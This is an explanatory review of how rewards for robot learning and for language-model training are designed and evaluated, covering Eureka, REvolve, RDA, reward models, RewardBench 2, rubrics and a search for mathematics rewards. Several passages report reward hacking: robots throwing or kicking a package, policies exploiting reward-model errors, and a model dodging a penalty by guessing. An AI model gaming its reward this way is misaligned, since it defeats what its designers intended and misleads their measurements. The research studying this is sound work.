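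Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that when people choose between two poor clips, their choice cannot show that both are poor. Ratings can show this, but Hazra and colleagues note that people would have to keep adjusting their scale during a search, because most early policies are bad and later ones improve.

People can judge a behaviour's style, such as the smoothness of a gait, and its safety, such as how much room a car leaves a pedestrian. They can also judge whether the behaviour follows an instruction about how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

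Viewers' verdicts, like task return, depend on both the reward and the learner, and adding viewers does not separate the two. If 20 people compare two rewards by watching one policy trained on each, they give a reliable opinion of those two policies, but training with another random seed might have reversed the result. Viewers can also easily miss rare accidents. If a policy crashes in 1% of clips, someone who watches 20 clips has an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

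### Twenty people and two runners

Eureka normally gives GPT-4 an automatic record of each training run. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, Eureka's developers replaced this record with a person's written comments on how the gait should look and what to correct. They then showed two videos, in random order, to 20 people unfamiliar with the work. One showed a runner trained on the reward found using the person's comments, and the other showed a runner trained on the best reward found using the automatic record.

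A large majority preferred the runner guided by human comments. It was slightly slower but had a safer and steadier gait, so a metric based on speed alone would have ranked the other runner higher.

If viewers had no real preference, 15 or more of the 20 would choose this runner only about 2% of the time, so a majority that large is good evidence of a real preference between these two videos. The study compared only two policies on one task, so the result is weak evidence about human comments in general.

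### Human choices as the fitness score

Hazra and colleagues' method, REvolve, uses human choices throughout the search. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards per generation for seven generations, and a policy is trained on each. It makes new rewards by changing one term of an earlier reward or combining the terms of two. REvolve keeps a new reward if its score is at least the average of the group it joins, whereas Eureka keeps only the best candidate.

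Ten people judged each generation of driving policies, and each person compared 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, with ties allowed. They also ticked boxes for aspects that were satisfactory or needed work, and these ticked boxes became written feedback for GPT-4. Each generation therefore required 200 comparisons and about three to four and a half hours of total viewing. Training a generation took much longer, about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors.

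The choices become scores through the *Elo system*, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each policy starts at 1,500. If policies A and B have scores $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}$$

and after the comparison A's score becomes

$$\sigma_A+32\,(f-E_A)$$

where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, applied to policies. Suppose A has 1,550 points and B has 1,450. Then $E_A=0.64$, and the possible updates are as follows.

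| Viewer's choice | Change for A | New score of A | New score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +11.5 | 1,561.5 | 1,438.5 |
| Tie | −4.5 | 1,545.5 | 1,454.5 |
| B | −20.5 | 1,529.5 | 1,470.5 |

When A is the favourite, it loses more points if it loses than it gains if it wins. The scores are relative to the group, so the best of a bad group can score as highly as the best of a good one.

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve in three simulated domains. They also wrote a metric for each domain, which let them run versions of REvolve and Eureka without human feedback.

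| Domain | Task | Expert-designed reward | Hand-written metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Drive safely through a neighbourhood for 1,000 steps | Terms from published practice, with weights tuned by grid search | Speed and position on the route, with a penalty for collisions |
| Humanoid | Run upright for 1,000 steps | Supplied with the Gymnasium library | Average forward speed, or 0 after a fall |
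| Robot hand | Unlatch and open a door within 400 steps | Supplied with Gymnasium-Robotics | Steps needed to open the door |

The driving baseline is stronger than many in this field because someone tuned its weights for the environment, but it was still a single design and was compared with the best of 112 candidates.

Elo scores from separate searches are not comparable, so Hazra and colleagues recruited new viewers to compare the best policies from all the methods in pairs. For driving, they also included a human expert driving in a simulator.

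| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

REvolve leads the expert-designed reward by 178 or 179 Elo points in every domain. By the Elo formula, viewers would choose REvolve's policy about 74% of the time. The human driver leads REvolve by only 11 points, so viewers would choose the human 52% of the time.

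These percentages are rough. A policy that beats six opponents in a row, each rated 1,500, reaches 1,586, so a score near the top of this table can come from only a few comparisons. More comparisons could have widened the gaps. Each search also ran with only two random seeds.

The new viewers had not taken part in the search, so they did not simply repeat their own earlier choices. The hand-written metric also ranked REvolve first among the trained policies in all three domains. Human feedback led to higher scores on that metric than automatic feedback did, although the automatic searches had used the metric to select rewards. But the human-guided searches received written comments as well as a different selection score, and the comparison does not show which of the two helped. On the humanoid task, the metric rated automatic REvolve and human-guided Eureka about equally, while viewers' ratings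 put Eureka 43 points higher, which predicts that viewers would prefer it in 56% of comparisons.

Hazra and colleagues tested the driving rewards beyond the policies viewers had seen by training new policies from scratch in two other environments. An episode ends early if the car crashes or breaks the speed limits.

| Driver | New landscape, metric | New landscape, steps out of 1,500 | Busier traffic, metric | Busier traffic, steps out of 1,000 |
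|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Expert-designed reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

REvolve's reward stayed ahead of the other two, which is better evidence about the reward than another vote on the original policy would be. The metric can also be misleading. In the busier environment, the scores were close, at 0.68 and 0.75, even though the human finished every drive and the REvolve car lasted 135 steps on average. Someone watching full episodes would notice this difference immediately. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, the short drives were partly due to the learner rather than the reward, which a viewer could not have known from the video.

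### A package that the robot should have pushed

A search with human viewers needs new judgements in every generation. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this job to a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input. Their system, RDA, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and divides it into subtasks, usually between five and ten.
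2. It writes four or eight reward programs, each a weighted sum of terms that correspond to the subtasks.
3. A policy trains on each reward, and the system records three trajectories per policy.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from each trajectory and scores every subtask 1, 0.5 or 0, with an explanation.
5. The reward with the highest average score survives. GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise an unclear subtask and write new rewards.

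The search runs for five rounds. In one HumanoidBench task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. After an early round, the robot moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and rewrote the reward so that credit for forward movement was scaled by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. Pushing with one hand therefore no longer earns anything from that term, whereas averaging contact scores of 1 and 0 would still give 0.5.

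Success on this task reached 100% early in the search, when alignment with the instruction was 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68. Eureka's reward scored 0.28 and produced a robot that threw the package to the target. The benchmark's human-designed reward scored 0.08 and produced a robot that kicked the package. Lee and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether this robot delivered the package. A figure caption describes the kick as a successful delivery, while the main text says that the robot reached the package but did not complete the delivery.

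The full test covered 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, such as inserting a charger, and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. Success was the share of episodes that met the benchmark's criterion. Lee and colleagues measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 grade videos from 1 to 5 on how well the robot followed the instruction, then rescaling the average.

| Tasks | Reward | Success | Alignment |
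|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | Sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| ManiSkill | Human-designed | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ManiSkill | RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HumanoidBench | Human-designed | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| HumanoidBench | Eureka | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| HumanoidBench | RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Eureka and RDA differ little on the tabletop tasks, where an instruction such as "insert the charger" mostly describes an end state. On the whole-body tasks, Eureka succeeds slightly more often, but RDA has much higher alignment. Choosing by success rate alone would therefore favour Eureka's reward, even though the robot trained with it throws the package.

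The comparison with human-designed rewards is less fair than the one with Eureka, which received the same instructions, language model and computing budget as RDA. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and the benchmark's designers could not have written their rewards to follow that wording. The low alignment score of 0.25 therefore partly reflects a requirement that the designers never had.

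Lee and colleagues say they divided the average alignment grade by 5, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the human-designed package reward. They must have used a different scaling, at least for that result. This does not affect the order of the methods, but it makes the 49% improvement over Eureka hard to interpret, because relative improvement depends on where the scale starts.

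### When similar models select and grade

GPT-5 selected RDA's rewards by how well the resulting behaviour followed the instruction, and GPT-4.1 then graded the behaviour on the same quality. Eureka's rewards were not selected this way. RDA's higher alignment could therefore come from better behaviour, from a closer fit to what these models rate highly, or from both.

Lee and colleagues added parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, the package and the charger, and the results show how much the visual step matters.

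| Version | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Plus training from the last round's best policy | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Plus visual analysis of trajectories | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Visual analysis produced most of the gain in alignment. It also raised success from 0.55 to 0.83. The benchmark's code measures success, so at least part of the improvement does not depend on GPT-4.1's scoring.

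Lee and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, as the grader to reduce bias. GPT-4.1 received only the instruction and the video, whereas GPT-5 received the candidate reward's code and the values of its terms. GPT-5's prompt instructed it to use those values as evidence, so a faulty term could influence the judgement of the reward that contained it, a problem that a separate grader avoids.

Using different models for the search and the grading does not remove mistakes that both models make. OpenAI developed both, and both worked from still images, up to 20 per query for GPT-5 and 50 for GPT-4.1. At those limits, if the images are evenly spaced over a 500-step episode, GPT-5 receives one every 25 steps and GPT-4.1 one every 10. A quick kick could happen between two images. The search could then keep a reward that produces such kicks, and the grader would miss them too.

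Each task received 60 grades, but these covered only 15 videos, five from each of three trained policies, because the model graded each video four times. Repeating a query reduces random variation in the model's answers but cannot correct a consistent error.

In describing their evaluation, Lee and colleagues do not compare GPT-4.1's grades with people's. On the cover page of the published version, they limit their claim to alignment as judged by GPT-4.1 and acknowledge that success was lower than Eureka's on some tasks. Readers can check the package example themselves by looking at the throw in the published frames and the hand-contact rule in the code, but the average over all the tasks depends on GPT-4.1's grades.

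People could check the grades by rating a random sample of the videos without knowing which method produced each one. Their ratings would be most useful for showing whether GPT-4.1's errors differ between methods. The measured gap between RDA and Eureka would be unaffected if GPT-4.1 overrated every video by the same amount, but it would be too large if GPT-4.1 mainly overlooked the faults that GPT-5 had also overlooked.

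In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) present LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models write rewards from a task description, invent performance metrics and rank the candidates by those metrics. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, without a human-written metric. They also find that the average candidate fails, so the outcome depends heavily on selecting the right one. But if a model misreads the task description, the same misreading can enter both the reward and the metric used to select it.

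### Different ratings for similar returns

Human judgements can also be wrong or inconsistent. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target, and Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops forward. Seven of them rated Reacher and six rated Hopper. The raters chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 levels.

Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the environment's own reward. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people have preferences the return does not capture. Their instructions to participants offer some support for this, since those for Reacher described slow, controlled movement as better, and staying near the target throughout as better than reaching it several times.

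Such a preference can distinguish between behaviours with equal returns. Suppose a reward counts only the distance to the target. One arm stays 5 cm away for the whole clip, while another alternates at each step between being on the target and 10 cm away. Without discounting, both get the same return, but a participant who followed the instructions would prefer the first. The rating then contains information that the return lacks, though the researchers set the standard, not the participant.

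Some of the differences are probably noise. Participants could extend their scale when they saw a clip worse than any before, so a rating of 2 might change meaning during the session. Even a perfectly consistent person can rate two nearly identical clips 2 and 3 if they fall on opposite sides of that person's cutoff.

Researchers could separate shared judgement from personal taste and noise by showing the same clips to several people, and some clips twice to the same person. They would put all the ratings on a common scale and subtract the part that the return predicts. If the remainders correlate at 0.4 between people and at 0.7 between one person's two ratings of the same clip, then about 40% of the remaining variance is shared judgement, 30% is personal taste and 30% is noise. This assumes that people are equally consistent and do not remember their first ratings.

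The distinction matters when ratings train a reward as well as when they test one. Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, takes one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted return and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating. If $\hat R$ is a clip's predicted rank, $c$ its rating and $\mu$ the average rating it would receive over many repetitions, the expected penalty is

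$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-c)^2\big]=(\hat R-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The reward cannot change the second term, so training pulls the rank towards the average rating. Random errors cancel out with enough data, but a consistent preference for slow movement or a consistent mistake shifts the average, and the method learns it.

Policies trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings. But the simulated ratings came from the environment's return, which Kharyal and colleagues also used to score the policies. If people had rewarded a quality that the return doesn't measure, the policies trained on their ratings could have scored lower while behaving more as people wanted. Asking people to compare videos of both sets of policies, without saying which was which, would test this.

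## Rewards for language models: agreement with experts and results of training

A language model's reward usually scores a whole answer, whereas a robot's reward usually scores every step. The score often comes from a *reward model*, a second language model that has learned from preferences and gives each answer a single number. Only the differences between scores for answers to the same question matter, so adding 10 to all of those scores changes nothing.

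As with other neural-network rewards, researchers test a reward model by its rankings. They collect pairs of answers and establish which answer in each pair is better, often by asking people or experts. The reward model's *accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. If there are no ties, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a TAC of 0.5.

### Equal accuracy, different spread

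Two reward models can be equally accurate and still train a language model at very different speeds. In a made-up example, an expert ranks four answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The language model writes A, B and C equally often and D almost never.

| Answer | Share of answers written | Wide reward model | Narrow reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
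| C | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| D | Almost 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both reward models wrongly rank C above B but rank the other five pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 83%. Their rewards also span the same range, but in the narrow model most of that range is the gap between D and the rest.

In *best-of-N selection*, the language model writes N answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the two reward models always select the same answer.

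Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an answer more likely if it scores above the language model's current average, and a larger difference produces a larger increase. Answer A scores 0.6 above the average under the wide reward model but only 0.06 above it under the narrow one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread of scores by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance from the mean score over the answers the language model tends to write. It is 0.187 for the wide reward model and 0.00187 for the narrow one.

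Some algorithms reduce the difference. GRPO, another policy-gradient method, divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation, which would eliminate the difference in this example.

### RewardBench 2 and two uses of a reward model

RewardBench, an early benchmark of reward models, became a poor guide to how well language models would perform after training as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, language models trained with the higher scorers on RewardBench tended to perform worse.

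Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are independent, it would pass 73% of these prompts ($0.9^3$).

Few of the labels are expert opinions.

| Domain | Prompts | How the team established which answers were right |
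|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | A language model produced off-topic answers on purpose |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check |

Prompts in the last domain have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. Part of the score there depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct ones.

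Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts results. For best-of-N selection, the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. Benchmark scores correlated with test results at 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among only the best few.

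The team trained the same language model with PPO on each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but well-matched reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about the same result, close to the 60.3 that a simpler training method had reached with the same preference data. Each PPO result came from the best checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings, which may have reduced some differences between reward models.

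Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different language model than the one being trained, or learned from a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model directly.

Training also changes the answers a reward model has to score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that good predictions on the original answers do not guarantee good behaviour once the language model starts writing different ones.

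### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on training time. For the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount, a policy-gradient method needs time at least proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where Var is the average reward variance at the start. The narrow reward model's variance is 100 times lower, so its minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. The limit applies even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

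The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. In place of human judgement, they used scores from a reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. For a sixth, they compressed the true reward's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
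|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from Pythia | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one learned reward model even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

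The −0.28 is negative because of the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers give the same ranking. The experiment shows that accuracy is not sufficient, but it doesn't show that accuracy on the language model's own answers is a bad guide to ordinary reward models.

High variance is not sufficient either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but because the model was inaccurate, it did not raise the true reward the most. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained. With longer training, the true reward can level off or fall as the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes, and a more accurate reward model helps prevent this.

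### Harmless mistakes and unsound reasons

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), by several of the same researchers, shows that some mistakes in a reward speed up training. In one simulation, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the language model starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer, training first concentrates on that answer and stalls there. If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored at −1, training goes straight to the best one. The less accurate reward therefore works better for training, as it does in Hungry-Thirsty.

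Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to allow for this. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every worse answer scores below the language model's current average, because training is unlikely to reinforce those answers. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to differ significantly from zero.

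Some reward models write an explanation before choosing an answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether these explanations were sound. In their example, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but its explanation cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. The researchers compared two reward models of nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks.

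| Measure | Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy | RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy | PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

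A language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, although its reward rose throughout.

Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if its explanation was also sound. This stricter score correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Much of that difference depends on one reward model, RRM-32B. Across the other six whose training results the paper tabulates, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The stricter score still correlates more strongly, but six reward models are too few to establish by how much.

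Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the soundness of other explanations against them. It also had the fewest unsound explanations of all the models tested, as expected when a model is graded against its own work. However, Lai and colleagues checked its verdicts against human annotators.

### Rubrics written by experts and by models

A rubric is the closest counterpart to an expert-designed reward because a person can write, read and dispute it. It lists criteria, usually weighted, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. For a question about chest pain, a doctor's rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 2 for asking about other symptoms. An answer that meets only the first criterion would earn 5/7, or about 0.71.

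Language models can also write rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The two models worked from reference answers, which substituted for an expert's knowledge. The researchers then used the rubrics as rewards to train smaller models with GRPO.

People who read generated rubrics tend to rate them well, and the experts in the *AdaRubric* study rated them only slightly below expert-designed ones. In *CriticGen* (2026), people rated rubrics for 240 question-answer pairs. Rubrics written for each question scored 3.97 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, compared with 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed rubric. These are averages of the scores after the raters had resolved their disagreements, so they don't show how much the raters agreed at first.

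The gap is larger in tests of how well a judge picks the better answer using a rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a finding that the same judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. The tasks and rubric generators differ from AdaRubric's, but a rubric can plausibly read well and still fail to separate good answers from bad. For example, the criterion "states the company's revenue" looks relevant but gives credit for a wrong figure.

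*FinAutoRubric* (2026) addresses this fault in rubrics for financial research. Its generated rubrics included the expert's expected value for more criteria than rival methods' rubrics did. The rival rubrics named most of the criteria but left out the values. The researchers measured agreement by scoring the same eight answers to each question with both the generated and the expert rubric. FinAutoRubric agreed best with the experts on two of three benchmarks. On the third, a rival agreed more, but the difference was within the noise. The expert rubrics for that benchmark list many facts that the questions never ask for, so a generated rubric that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

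*Rubricon* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, including with doctors' rubrics for health conversations, and adds 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains its rubric generator on similar pairs, rewarding it whenever its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. As with TAC, a fair test would need pairs not used in training.

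Training results are harder to compare. AdaRubric trained web-browsing agents with PPO on several automatic rewards. After 3,000 steps, the success rate was 27.4% with the better version of AdaRubric, 21.2% with Prometheus, a language model built for grading, and 18.7% with a single overall score from GPT-4. The generated rubrics therefore beat the other automatic graders, but these results don't show how expert rubrics would have done.

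A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes using expert rubrics to train models of 4 to 235 billion parameters on complex instructions. The benefits carried over to agent benchmarks that the models had not trained on. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* also reports that expert rubrics train models well, and compares its results with those of a project that used generated rubrics. The two projects used different base models and training methods, so the paper calls the comparison suggestive.

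That paper attributes the success of expert rubrics partly to credit for partial progress. Shang and colleagues found that such credit can also hurt training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only when both were met. If one constraint was much easier at the start, the partial reward could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In other cases the partial reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. An expert can't tell from a rubric alone which reward will work, because that also depends on what the model can already do.

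A controlled experiment would train two copies of a language model on the same questions with the same judge, changing only who wrote the rubrics. Experts would then compare the two models' answers without seeing the rubrics, because scoring with either set would favour the model trained on it.

### A search for mathematical reasoning rewards

*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) applied a Eureka-style search to school mathematics. In each of five rounds, the language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions in Python. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, was trained with each one for 500 steps, and Kimi K2 received the ranked results before the next round. Each candidate was added to three fixed rewards, two for answer format and one for correctness.

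The ten best candidates fall into three types.

| Type | What it scores | Number in top ten | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The written reasoning | 4 | 0.759 |
| Hybrid | The reasoning and the final answer | 4 | 0.757 |
| Outcome | The final answer | 2 | 0.695 |

Process and hybrid rewards did equally well. The top three process rewards averaged 0.785, so the fourth must have scored about 0.68, below the average outcome reward. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that outcome rewards added little because one of the fixed rewards already checked the answer. The table therefore can't show how process rewards would perform alone.

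F1 usually balances two kinds of error, but here it contains no more information than accuracy, which in this study means the share of test questions the trained model gets right. Ahmadi and colleagues count every question as correct, wrong or unreadable, and with those definitions

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.660 gives 0.795, exactly as they report. "Reward quality" in this study means the trained model's test score and nothing else, since no expert rated the rewards.

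The finding about code length has the same limit, because length did not predict training results. Across all 50 rewards, the correlation between the number of lines and F1 was 0.04, and the ten best rewards averaged 24.0 lines, compared with 20.5 for the ten worst.

The best combination of five rewards reached 66.0% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the fixed rewards alone. Retraining with two more seeds gave an average of 64.6% over the three runs, so one lucky run cannot explain the gain. However, the same 1,319 test questions were used to rank the candidates, guide the search and compute the final scores. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. When correct numbers outside the required tags were accepted, the accuracy of a combination of three rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%. The paper does not report this figure for the fixed rewards alone.

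A control with five randomly chosen rewards got only 2.4% of questions right, which Ahmadi and colleagues take as evidence for their ranking. But that draw included the worst reward. About 72% of random draws would have included none of the three rewards that failed disastrously, so several draws would have made a fairer control.

The top-ranked reward would worry an expert reader because it scores reasoning by the number of non-empty lines, whatever they contain. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none. The totals below add the fixed reward for correctness and assume equal formatting.

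| Final answer | Lines of reasoning | Correctness | Lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3 or more | 3.0 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Exact | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Within 10% | 3 or more | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Exact | None | 3.0 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Far off | 3 or more | −1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Under this reward, three lines of nonsense followed by a nearly correct answer score almost as high as one good line followed by the exact answer. Ahmadi and colleagues looked for padding in the trained model's output and found that correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.47 and 5.51 on average) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic. This makes simple padding unlikely, though they accept that subtler exploits are possible. A comparison with a model trained without this reward would show how much the reward lengthened the reasoning.

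Reading the reward functions would also have caught one of the three disastrous ones. It subtracted a point whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to discourage copying. The model learned to avoid writing the right number in its reasoning and then guessed. Its accuracy was 5.5%. The worst reward looked more sensible. It gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and fewer points for a correct answer with longer reasoning. The model stopped reasoning before it had learned to solve the problems, and only 3% of its answers were right.
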